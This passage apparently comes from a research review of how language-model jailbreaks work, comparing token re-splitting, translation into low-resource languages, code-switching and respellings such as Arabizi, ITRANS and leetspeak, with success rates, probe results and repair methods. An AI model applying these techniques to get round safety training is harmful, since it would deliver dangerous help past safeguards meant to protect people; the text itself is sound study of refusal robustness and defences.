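| Model | Attack success | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
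|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.320 → 0.005 | 0.575 → 0.551 | 0.759 → 0.684 | 0.693 → 0.477 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.385 → 0.095 | 0.532 → 0.428 | 0.745 → 0.653 | 0.730 → 0.503 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.400 → 0.020 | 0.597 → 0.558 | 0.823 → 0.790 | 0.682 → 0.636 |

The researchers ran a new search against each trained model, so these rates reflect more than resistance to old splits. But the rates probably overstate harm. In a hand check of 56 earlier-round replies that the automated judge had labeled unsafe, only 39 gave harmful help.

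OLMo lost the least, and its refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous barely changed, from 6.5% to 6.8%, while Llama's rose from 6% to 19%. A second version of the training, which matches activations at the end of the prompt instead of predictions, worked about as well against re-splitting but cut Gemma's GSM8K score from 0.745 to 0.204. Consistency training also doesn't protect against jailbreaks in general. The version in the table made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to an attack that appends a string of text to the request, and the attack's success rate on OLMo rose from 0.655 to 0.816.

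### Training on harmless prompts alone

Consistency training includes practice reading split text, so its success doesn't by itself separate the two explanations. Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of OLMo-2-7B on harmless prompts only, with the same objective and equally deep splits, which gave it the reading practice without the harmful requests. They trained another copy on both harmful and harmless prompts in canonical tokens only, using a slightly different objective that made little difference elsewhere.

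The last column shows the distance at the final layer between the activations for attacked harmful prompts and those for the same prompts in canonical tokens. A distance of 0 means the activations are identical.

| Training of OLMo-2-7B | Attack success | Refusal probe under attack | Distance from canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.317 | 0.583 |
| Harmless and harmful prompts, canonical tokens | 0.325 | – | – |
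| Harmless prompts only, re-split | 0.315 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Harmless and harmful prompts, re-split | 0.020 | 0.921 | 0.013 |

Training on harmless prompts removed about three-quarters of the distance, but the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time and the refusal probe barely improved. Training on harmful prompts in canonical tokens didn't help much either. Successful attacks became rare only when training included harmful prompts in unusual splits.

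The copy trained on harmless prompts did not recover most of its refusals, as it should have if poor reading had been the main obstacle. Its reading had probably improved, since its activations on re-split harmless prompts were as close to normal as those of the copy trained on both harmless and harmful prompts. The result therefore favours gaps in safety training as the explanation. It is stronger evidence than the similar ASCII art experiment, in which GPT-3.5 was trained on single letters but attacked with whole words, because here the training and the attack both used full prompts in random or searched splits.

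The fine-tuning doesn't seem to have damaged refusals in general. Wolf and colleagues report that the trained models they re-tested still refused at least 97% of harmful requests in canonical tokens. But it could still have damaged refusals on unusual input. When the researchers made eight random spelling changes to each harmful request, the model gave unsafe replies to 19.5% of them before fine-tuning, 26.5% after fine-tuning on harmless prompts, and none after fine-tuning on both harmless and harmful prompts.

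These results don't entirely rule out the reading explanation. The three-quarters figure applies to the final layer, and in the middle layers harmless practice removed only about half the distance. Harmless prompts also contain few words like "malware" or "launder", so the model may have had less practice at rebuilding the words that would trigger a refusal. A topic probe on that copy of the model would help settle this. If the probe identified the subjects of attacked requests as well as it did in canonical tokens, the remaining failures could hardly be failures to read.

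The model's problem was also narrower than not knowing what is harmful. Consistency training did not add that knowledge. It used only the original model's own behaviour on 320 harmful requests in new splits, and the effect carried over to 200 requests outside the training set. Training on milder splits, which made prompts only 1.28 times as long, was less effective, reducing attack success to 0.165 rather than 0.020. Refusal spread more easily to new requests than to more severe splits, which fits the idea that it is tied to the form of the input.

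### What the probes leave open

The probe results alone would not support these conclusions, because a probe can show that activations contain some information without showing that the model uses it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a review of interpretability research). In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into thousands of features. They compared the features that a truthfulness probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers, and found that only about 12% overlapped. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6% of the answers, while removing the same number of shared features changed at least twice as many.

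The steering experiment on OLMo is the kind of intervention this problem needs, but it doesn't validate the refusal probe, because the researchers steered with a direction from layer 16 and read the probe at layer 32. The probe may also respond partly to wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), similar probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

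Refitting the probe recovered nothing in the untrained model, so Wolf and colleagues argue that the attack removes the refusal signal rather than moving it to a direction the probe can't detect. But they refitted the probe on canonical prompts, which for that model is the same kind of data the original probe had used. Fitting it on harmful and harmless re-split prompts would be a fairer test.

It also matters where the probe is applied. Wolf and colleagues applied both probes at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues had found that models encode whether they will refuse at this position, but encode whether the request is harmful at the end of the request. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, show how much this choice can change the conclusion. They studied 138 chat models fine-tuned on ordinary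 harmless data, 84 of which had become clearly more willing to answer harmful requests. In those 84, a probe at the last template token typically missed 39% of harmful requests, while the corresponding probe at the end of the request missed at most 3%.

Those models received canonical tokens, so the finding may not apply to re-split text. If it does, OLMo detects the harm in a re-split request but doesn't refuse. If the harm signal is also missing at the end of the request, OLMo fails earlier, by not detecting the harm. The existing probes can't distinguish these two cases, but in either case better reading of harmless text was not enough to restore refusals.

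## Requests in languages with little training data

Researchers call languages with little text online, such as Zulu or Guarani, low-resource languages. Both explanations are plausible when a jailbreak translates a request into one of these languages. The model learned little of the language in pretraining, so it may misread the request, and its safety training probably included few refusals in that language.

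In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and sorted the replies by hand. The table gives percentages for English and the four low-resource languages.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Zulu | 53 | 17 | 30 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43 | 45 | 12 |
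| Hmong | 29 | 5 | 67 |
| Guarani | 16 | 18 | 66 |

The study became known for its 79% success rate, the share of requests that worked in at least one of the four languages. The equivalent rate for four well-resourced languages was 11%. In the same year, Deng and colleagues found that requests in low-resource languages drew unsafe replies about three times as often as those in high-resource ones, according to *Minionese*.

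Yong and colleagues describe the failures as mismatched generalization but acknowledge that they show how the attack works, not why. Many of the unclear replies suggest that GPT-4 read the requests poorly. It often just named the language or translated the request into English, and it sometimes took a request for a hacking "script" to be about a play. The replies counted as answers may also overstate the danger, as Souly and colleagues found when they repeated the Scots Gaelic attack.

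### Safety training in the missing languages

If safety training failed only because it left out a language, adding examples in that language should fix the problem. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Language Barrier* with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They translated a standard set of safety examples to cover five well-resourced languages, including English, and five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu, then trained the model on all ten together.

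They measured the harmful rate, which is the percentage of relevant replies that were harmful, and the following rate, which is the percentage of all replies that were relevant. Relevant replies exclude nonsense and off-topic text.

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate: well-resourced | Harmful rate: low-resource | Following rate: well-resourced | Following rate: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
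| No safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Trained on example replies | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Training on example replies lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in the well-resourced languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones. Training the model on one low-resource language at a time did not make it safer even in that language. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is in pretraining. A model that can barely read Igbo can learn little from refusals written in it.

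By contrast, training on re-split harmful prompts made successful attacks on OLMo rare. OLMo could already read much of the re-split text, while Llama 2 probably couldn't read much Igbo. However, Llama 2's safety examples were machine translations, which may have been poor in languages such as Kamba. Training on them also did little to make Llama 2's replies relevant in any language, so the harmful rates in the first three rows cover only a minority of its replies.

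### A harm signal that falls short

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) computed a refusal direction from English requests and removed it while models answered harmful requests in other languages. It also ran the experiment with directions computed from three other languages. As *Minionese* summarises the results, removing the English direction worked almost perfectly in the other languages, and the directions from different languages were nearly parallel. Jailbreaks persisted because the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were less cleanly separated outside English.

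The claim covers only "safety-aligned" languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) uses the earlier study's test, which counts a language as safety-aligned if the model refuses most harmful requests in it. A refusal direction shared among such languages doesn't establish what happens in a language where the model seldom refuses.

Aziz and colleagues disagree that weak separation is the main problem. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, ranked by share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones, and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at about 10% even in the low-resource group.

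The researchers take this as a sign that the models were still working normally on harmless requests. This evidence is weak because their automated judge counted irrelevant and garbled replies as non-refusals.

Their measurements of activations are more informative. They averaged activations from the ten well-resourced languages to get one direction from harmless to harmful requests. Removing this direction cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. They used the same direction to score requests in the remaining languages and measured separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, including several in which the models rarely refused.

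AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a refusal seems to require a high enough score. In the invented example below, a model refuses any request that scores above 5.

| Language | Scores of four harmful requests | Scores of four harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Low-resource | 3, 4, 5.5, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3.5 |

In the well-resourced language, the model refuses all four harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. In the low-resource language, its activations still rank the requests almost perfectly. In 15 of the 16 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, the harmful one scores higher, so the AUC is 0.94. But only two of the four harmful requests score above the threshold of 5, so the model refuses only those two. With a threshold of 2.5, it would refuse all four, plus one harmless request.

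Aziz and colleagues found this kind of downward shift in all three models. When they added the direction to Qwen's activations, refusals in low-resource languages rose, but they had to add more of it than in well-resourced languages. They call the failures "action failures" because the information was present and the model did not act on it.

The shift could still come from poor reading, since a model that only half understands a dangerous word might well produce a weaker harm signal. Or the model may read the request properly, but safety training, done mostly in English, set a threshold suited to English scores. These measurements can't distinguish between the two causes.

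### Resetting the threshold

The researchers built a repair that doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier, based on directions from the well-resourced languages, labels each request as harmful or harmless. If a request is labeled harmful, the system adds the harm direction to the model's activations. Otherwise it removes the direction. The classifier needs only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in a new language to adjust its threshold.

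Across the six low-resource languages, the unmodified models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.9% of harmless ones, a harm gap of about 34 percentage points. The new method raised the average gap by about 20 points, to 54.5. Of two earlier steering methods given the same data, CAST left the gap almost unchanged at 33.6, and AdaSteer reduced it to 6.8.

The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama, whose average harm gap rose from 26.6 to 41.5 when the repair used them and fell to 19.0 when it didn't. A threshold that works for German or Japanese may not work for Khmer.

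Even after the repair, the models refused only 67.2% of harmful requests in these languages, compared with 87.9% in well-resourced ones. In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had labelled a harmful request as harmless. But in 68% of Qwen's, the classifier had correctly labelled the request as harmful and the system had added the direction, and Qwen still did not refuse.

Qwen's results in Amharic are the most extreme. Before the repair, it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. The classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests, yet Qwen failed to refuse 52.1% of them even with the direction added. A threshold set too high can't explain those failures. Qwen may not have learned to refuse in Amharic, or it may have written garbled Amharic that the judge counted as a non-refusal. Qwen had a different problem in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5%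 of harmful requests but also 39.8% of harmless ones. In both languages, its harm gap was close to zero before the repair, as one would expect if Qwen could hardly read them.

### Eighteen languages and four kinds of rewriting

*Minionese* adds other ways of using a foreign language. It starts from 385 harmful requests and pairs each with a harmless one of the same structure, so that a request for a letter inciting violence against a group becomes one for a letter encouraging peace towards it. The study rewrote every pair in four ways for each of 18 languages:

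- **Translation** of the whole request.
- **Code-switching**, which translates only the words that differ between the harmful and harmless versions and leaves the rest in English.
- **Transliteration**, which translates the request and then spells it in another script. For most languages this means romanization, or writing the words in Latin letters.
- **Translationese**, which translates the request, translates it back into English, and translates it once more.

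The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. With ordinary translation, the attack success rate on Llama rose from about 8% in the best-resourced languages to nearly 80% in the least-resourced ones, and reached 100% in Yoruba. In the least-resourced group, the success rate averaged about 55% on Qwen and 35% on Aya. The extra round of translation made a large difference in some languages the models read fairly well, such as Korean, where it raised the success rate on Aya from 14% to 51%.

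Romanization had its greatest effect in languages with plenty of training data. It succeeded 97% of the time with Chinese on Llama, 98% with Korean on Aya and 99% with Hindi on Llama. The models can read these languages but were probably trained on far less text that writes them in Latin letters. *Minionese* argues that romanization destroys the harm signal before it can reach the refusal mechanism, but its probe results are for ordinary translation, so this remains a conjecture. Its romanized Chinese also omits tone marks, which makes many words ambiguous, so part of the meaning may be lost for any reader.

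Romanizing Yoruba or Scots Gaelic should change little because both are already written in Latin letters, yet the success rate on Qwen fell to zero, from 75% for Yoruba and 90% for Scots Gaelic. *Minionese* attributes the pattern to script but doesn't explain why the model would refuse every request when the text is nearly unchanged. Its romanization figures need some caution until someone explains this drop.

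Code-switching worked with languages in every resource group. On Llama, it succeeded 82% of the time with Yoruba and 85% with Zulu. Only the revealing words are foreign, so the model may guess them from the surrounding English, as it may with ArtPrompt's drawn words. Like ArtPrompt, this study did not test that by replacing the words with blanks.

### Two results for Yoruba

*Minionese* also trained probes to separate the harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. In all but the least-resourced group, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, even in languages where attacks often succeeded. This fits the account that the harm signal is too weak to trigger refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, however, the AUC fell close to 0.5 in the late layers. *Minionese* concludes that in the lowest-resource languages the models fail before they recognise harm.

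Aziz and colleagues also tested Yoruba, though not Zulu, on models including Llama and Qwen. Even their weakest results were far above chance. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

One difference between the findings is the layer measured. Aziz and colleagues took their scores from the middle of each network, at layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen, while the near-chance results come from late layers. Both findings could be correct if a harm signal forms in the middle layers and fades before the end.

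Token position is a less likely cause, because both studies took these measurements at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that this position mainly reflects the decision to refuse, so what Aziz and colleagues call a harmfulness direction may be partly a refusal direction. Measuring at the end of the user's instruction would better test whether the models recognise harm in Yoruba.

The choice of harmless requests probably matters most. Aziz and colleagues took theirs from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so the harmless requests differ from the harmful ones in subject and style as well as in harm. A model that only vaguely understands a Yoruba request could still place it nearer to hacking than to cooking. The paired requests in *Minionese* differ by a few words, so a model that misses those words has no other way to distinguish them. *Minionese* also trained its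 probes on each language separately, which should have made the task easier than using a direction learned from other languages.

The disagreement may thus be about how much of a request the models read. They may pick up the general topic of a Yoruba request but miss the words that make it harmful. Researchers could test this by applying the direction from Aziz and colleagues to the matched pairs, at both token positions and in every layer.

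### Non-refusals that are not answers

*Minionese* counts a reply as a successful attack if a safety classifier doesn't label it a refusal. Before scoring, it discards replies that are very short, contain invalid characters or are in an unexpected language. A fluent reply on the wrong subject would pass these checks, so the success rate can include off-topic replies.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues sent six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. Each percentage in the table is based on about 120 replies.

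| Model | English: refused | English: harmful | English: understood | Yoruba: refused | Yoruba: harmful | Yoruba: understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 13 | 98 | 55 | 6 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 18 | 50 | 1 | 41 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 16 | 74 | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Aya 101 | 5 | 60 | 68 | 0 | 25 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 34 | 82 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 | 13 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

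Llama 3.1 8B refused no requests in Yoruba, which is consistent with the 100% success rate reported in *Minionese*. But the raters found that it understood only 8% of the requests and gave harmful replies to 11%. Sometimes it repeated the prompt. The two studies used different requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 100% and 11% is wide enough to suggest that the model didn't understand the request in most of the "successes" *Minionese* reported.

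The same explanation doesn't work for GPT-4o mini, which understood at least 72% of the Yoruba requests, refused 1%, and gave more than twice as many harmful replies as it did in English. It read the language well enough to help but rarely refused, as the missing-training explanation predicts. Gemini 2.0 Flash read Yoruba even better and refused 55% of the requests, so a model can read the language well and also refuse. One language can therefore produce either kind of failure, depending on the model.

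*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, putting harmful requests into African languages increased confusion more than it increased harmful answers. The study tested 16 models, including several from 2026, on requests that native speakers had corrected or adapted. It sorted replies into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", which are neither. Refusals fell from 78.1% in English to an average of 62.7% across six African languages. Deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, while harmful answers barely changed, from 15.8% to 17.2%. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have shown the success rate rising from 22% to 37%.

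Models differed widely around the average. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of harmful answers rose from 13.9% to 32.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 10.9% to 7.5%. Deflection isn't always a sign of poor reading, since Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of requests even in English. The labels are also uncertain, because the model that assigned them agreed with the majority of human raters only 65% of the time. Agreement ranged from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili.

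*TukaBench* includes two comparisons in which models deflected fewer requests. On a set of requests about African settings, Grok-4.3 deflected 27% of the Amharic ones, compared with 50% for the older Grok-3. Its refusals rose by about 17 points and its harmful answers by 5. Better reading therefore led mostly to refusals, although the newer model may also have had better safety training. The researchers also mixed English into the African-language requests, which reduced deflections without changing the model. Harmful answers fell slightly on average in all six models reported. Both results suggest that the models had failed to refuse some requests because they could not read them.

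The contrast between models that understand these languages poorly and models that understand them well is sharper when the models retrieve web pages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models a harmful request and a link to a page that would help with it. When the requests were in four lower-resource languages, the share of harmful replies after the model opened the page fell from 64% to 53% in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The drop was mainly on requests these models failed to understand. In four commercial models, the share rose from 47% to 61%.

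The commercial models also opened the harmful links more often in Igbo (73% of the time) than in English (39%). For harmless requests, they opened links about 95% of the time in both languages. This looks like a loss of caution specific to harmful requests, but a model that opens links by default would show the same pattern if it failed to understand the requests in Igbo. The rise in harmful replies is harder to attribute to poor reading, though the retrieved page supplied much of their content.

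### Keeping only the requests a model understood

Comparing refusal rates only on the requests that a model read correctly can mislead about which explanation is right. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* that translation changes which requests the model understands, so the requests that remain may not be comparable with the original set.

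For example, suppose a tester has 50 harmful requests in everyday words and 50 in technical ones. In English, the model understands all 100 and refuses 45 of the everyday requests and 25 of the technical ones, for an overall refusal rate of 70%. In a low-resource language, it understands only the everyday requests and refuses 40 of them, or 80%. Its refusal rate on the everyday requests is lower than the 90% in English, but the model seems safer because its refusal rate across all the requests it understands rose from 70% to 80%.

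Zhou and colleagues measured how much one of their results changed when they kept only the requests the model understood. They divided each harmful request into the part that asks for something ("write a script") and the part that describes the harmful act, then translated one of the two into Spanish or Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 5.3 percentage points more often when the asking part was translated, in both languages, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They separately asked Gemini to recover the two parts from each prompt, and it recovered both in 70.4% of cases. When they kept only requests understood in both versions, the difference became 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese.

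Those changes are small, but in an earlier pilot the same restriction cut an effect on unsafe replies from 7.2 points to 3.8. The bias could be larger for Yoruba or Amharic, where a model's understanding varies much more from request to request. Zhou and colleagues avoided the mistake in the invented example by keeping only requests that the model understood in both languages. But their result applies only to the requests that are easiest for the model to read, which may be the ones it most readily refuses.

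The problem gets worse when raters judge understanding from the reply, because a short refusal gives little sign that the model understood. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini appears to understand English less often than Yoruba (50% compared with 72%), almost certainly because it refused 47% of the English requests. Keeping only the "understood" replies would remove many refusals and make the model look more dangerous in English than it is. A reading test without free replies, such as Bin Safi's multiple-choice questions, avoids this error.

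The harmful rate used by Shen and colleagues has a related weakness, because it leaves out irrelevant replies. In the well-resourced languages, Meta's chat version of Llama 2 had a harmful rate of 35.6%, compared with 77.4% for the untrained model. But 90.8% of the chat version's replies were relevant, compared with 33.0% of the untrained model's. Multiplying each model's two averages suggests that the chat version gave harmful answers to more requests overall, about 32% compared with 26%, even though it refused far more often when its reply was relevant.

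## Arabic, Hindi and English requests respelled in other characters

Respelling a request changes its characters but keeps its language and words, so a missing refusal has fewer possible explanations than it would after translation. Respelling is also an everyday habit for the many Arabic and Hindi speakers who type in Latin letters online. *Minionese* argues that romanization destroys the harm signal before it can trigger a refusal, but does not test this.

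In November 2026, Bin Safi published the most direct test so far of whether models can read respelled requests. The study covers ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model received the same 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, and in one respelling of each.

### Three respellings

Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that English lacks. For example, the word for "sweet" can be written "7lw". Arabizi has no standard spelling. In a survey reported in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), Algerian speakers spelled the word for "question" at least six ways, including "sou2al", "so2al" and "soual". A model can learn Arabizi only from examples, so it may fail just because pretraining contained little of it.

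ITRANS converts Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, into ordinary keyboard characters by fixed rules. Bin Safi argues that a lack of examples alone can't explain a model's failure to read ITRANS, because the rules are enough to recover the original text. The model does need to know the rules, and most of the models tested did.

Leetspeak replaces some letters of English words with digits. Both versions are in English, so poor knowledge of the language can't explain a failure.

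The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused, first in the usual script and then respelled.

| Model | Arabic → Arabizi | Devanagari → ITRANS | English → Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 93 → 56 | 96 → 59 | 98 → 46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 → 4 | 96 → 6 | 99 → 40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78 → 12 | 86 → 18 | 98 → 88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97 → 24 | 99 → 26 | 98 → 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94 → 5 | 84 → 14 | 98 → 16 |
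| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 → 12 | 90 → 24 | 99 → 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94 → 14 | 90 → 24 | 98 → 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 → 12 | 90 → 9 | 95 → 46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 42 | 98 → 52 | 98 → 89 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97 → 74 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 78 |

Refusals fell in all 30 comparisons, which fits either explanation.

### Testing reading without a reply

Refusals don't show whether a model read the request. Gemma-3-1B refused 59% of the ITRANS requests, more than any other model except the largest, and gave no on-topic answers to the rest. But when Bin Safi asked it to convert ITRANS back to Devanagari, its output was at least half right for only 22.5% of requests. Many of its refusals were probably reactions to strange-looking text.

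That conversion task is one of two reading tests in which the model doesn't respond to the request. A program compares the model's Devanagari with the correct text, character by character, and gives a similarity from 0 to 1. Five of the six models reached 0.5 on at least 97.5% of the requests. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, but their average similarities were 0.77 to 0.93. A model might still convert the letters without understanding the words, much as a person can sound out words in an unfamiliar language.

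The other is the multiple-choice test of meaning, scored from the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. It uses 50 requests per respelling and rotates the correct option through all four positions. Without the rotation, Gemma-3-1B chose B in only 2 of 180 trials.

The wrong options are the requests that share the most words with the right one and are closest to it in length, so recognising one word is rarely enough to answer correctly. Bin Safi also runs a format check, which shows the text in its native script and includes an exact copy among the options. A model that picks the copy 90% of the time or less can't handle the question format, so its reading score is discarded. Six of the 18 combinations of model and respelling failed this check.

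In ten of the remaining twelve, the models chose the right meaning more than 76% of the time. Qwen3-4B scored 78.5% on Arabizi but refused only 5% of the Arabizi requests, compared with 94% of those in Arabic.

Arabizi spells out the sounds of Arabic, so a model might match sounds instead of meanings. Bin Safi therefore repeated the test on five models with the four options in English. Qwen3-4B's score on Arabizi fell to 56.5%, and all the scores were between 47% and 75.5%.

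Bin Safi compares these scores directly with engagement, the share of replies that answer or refuse the actual request. But a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. If it knows the answer to a share k of the requests and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

For Qwen3-4B on Arabizi, k = (0.565 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.42. The table applies this correction to scores on the test with English options. All figures in the table are percentages.

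| Model | Arabizi: score | Arabizi: corrected | Arabizi: engaged | ITRANS: score | ITRANS: corrected | ITRANS: engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5 | 42 | 4 | 68.5 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0 | 51 | 10 | 75.5 | 67 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 51 | 16 | 70.5 | 61 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.0 | 41 | 32 | 61.5 | 49 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 34 | 20 | 47.0 | 29 | 32 |

The three Qwen models could identify far more requests than they engaged with, even after the correction. For Gemma-3-4B the differences are only 9 and 5 points, and Llama-3.1-8B engaged with slightly more ITRANS requests than it could identify. With 50 requests per test, differences that small could be due to chance. The evidence that models can read text they don't respond to is therefore strong for Qwen but uncertain for Gemma and Llama.

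According to *My Answer is C* (2024), answer-letter probabilities often differ from the answer a chat model writes. In *Look at the Text* (2024), they mostly understated what models knew. For example, a Llama 2 model scored 34.9% on a general-knowledge test by letter probabilities and 43.1% by its written answers. If the same is true here, the reading scores are too low and the gap is larger than it looks.

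A more basic problem is that, during an ordinary reply, the model may never form the representation that lets it choose correctly. *RomanLens* (2025) found that models represent concepts similarly whether the input is in native or romanized script, but it tested translation, where the model is also asked for the meaning directly.

### What the models wrote instead of refusing

A language model sorted all 12,000 replies to the harmful requests. The table gives the results as percentages, averaged over the ten models.

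| Reply | Arabic | Arabizi | Devanagari | ITRANS | English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 93.2 | 25.4 | 92.5 | 31.8 | 98.0 | 47.8 |
| Off topic | 1.2 | 64.2 | 1.4 | 57.5 | 0.1 | 51.8 |
| On topic | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Unusable | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Models refused respelled requests less often, but off-topic text replaced nearly all the lost refusals. Models gave on-topic replies slightly less often to Arabizi than to Arabic. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in only 116 of the 548 on-topic replies. Such content appeared in at most 4.5% of any model's replies to any one respelling, and in up to 5% of replies to requests in their usual script.

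Most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers, as they would have if missing safety training were the only cause. This is strong evidence against that explanation for models of this size.

Replies were limited to 96 tokens, so some may have ended before reaching any dangerous detail. Bin Safi checked this by letting five of the models write up to 256 tokens in reply to 750 respelled requests, and 11 replies contained specific harmful content. Longer replies might contain more, but a longer limit is unlikely to turn many off-topic replies into answers to the original request.

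Older commercial models often misread Arabizi too. For *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024), Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet and sorted the replies by hand. One reply to a question about making a bomb was about an Egyptian desert called "the bomb". The table gives percentages, and the rest of the replies only translated the request.

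| Form | GPT-4: misunderstood | GPT-4: refused | GPT-4: unsafe | Claude: misunderstood | Claude: refused | Claude: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabizi with digits | 61 | 17 | 3 | 52 | 45 | 2 |
| Arabizi without digits | 46 | 32 | 10 | 33 | 61 | 5 |
| Latin letters with accents | 29 | 36 | 12 | 7 | 90 | 3 |

The models understood some spellings better than others. As GPT-4 misunderstood fewer requests, it refused more often and also gave more unsafe answers. Better understanding made Claude refuse much more often, though at least 14% of its refusals of accented text were about copyright. Al Ghanim and colleagues call for safety training in every written form of the language. The models' unsafe answers support that, but most of the missing refusals on Arabizi with digits were due to misunderstandings.

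Bin Safi also compared refusals with reading scores for each request. The models refused 18% of the requests whose meaning they had identified and 8% of the others. They were therefore more likely to refuse a request they could identify, but they still didn't refuse most of those requests.

Across the ten models, refusal of harmful Arabizi correlated with engagement with harmless Arabizi at 0.96. Bin Safi takes this as a sign that models refuse when they can read the script. However, the engagement measure counts refusals of harmless requests as engagement, so a model that refuses anything odd would score high on both measures. Separate refusal rates for the harmless requests would show how much of the correlation comes from such models.

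### Asking the model to decode first

If a model can read a respelled request but doesn't do so while answering, telling it to read the request first should bring the refusals back. Bin Safi asked five models to rewrite each request in its usual script, then sent each model its own version as a new request. The table gives the percentage refused, averaged over the five models, with 50 requests per respelling.

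| Respelling | Sent as respelled | After the model's own decoding | Sent in the usual script |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRANS | 33 | 67 | 93 |
| Leetspeak | 51 | 59 | 99 |
| Arabizi | 22 | 24 | 93 |

Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and respelling. The largest recovery was Gemma-3-4B's on ITRANS, where refusals rose from 34% to 86%. The model refused 100% of the same requests in Devanagari, so the rise closed (86 − 34)/(100 − 34) = 79% of the gap.

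Models that decoded more accurately generally recovered more of their refusals, with a correlation of 0.62 across the 15 combinations. In one extreme combination, Llama-3.2-3B decoded Leetspeak badly and its refusals fell from 74% to 42%. Leaving out this combination lowers the correlation only to about 0.58.

On ITRANS text, most models could convert the requests when asked, but when answering normally they mostly wrote about something else. They refused far more often once they had their own conversion in front of them. The restored refusals fit both explanations, but the off-topic replies favour the one in which models fail to read the input. Models trained to reason before they answer may decode the text without being told to.

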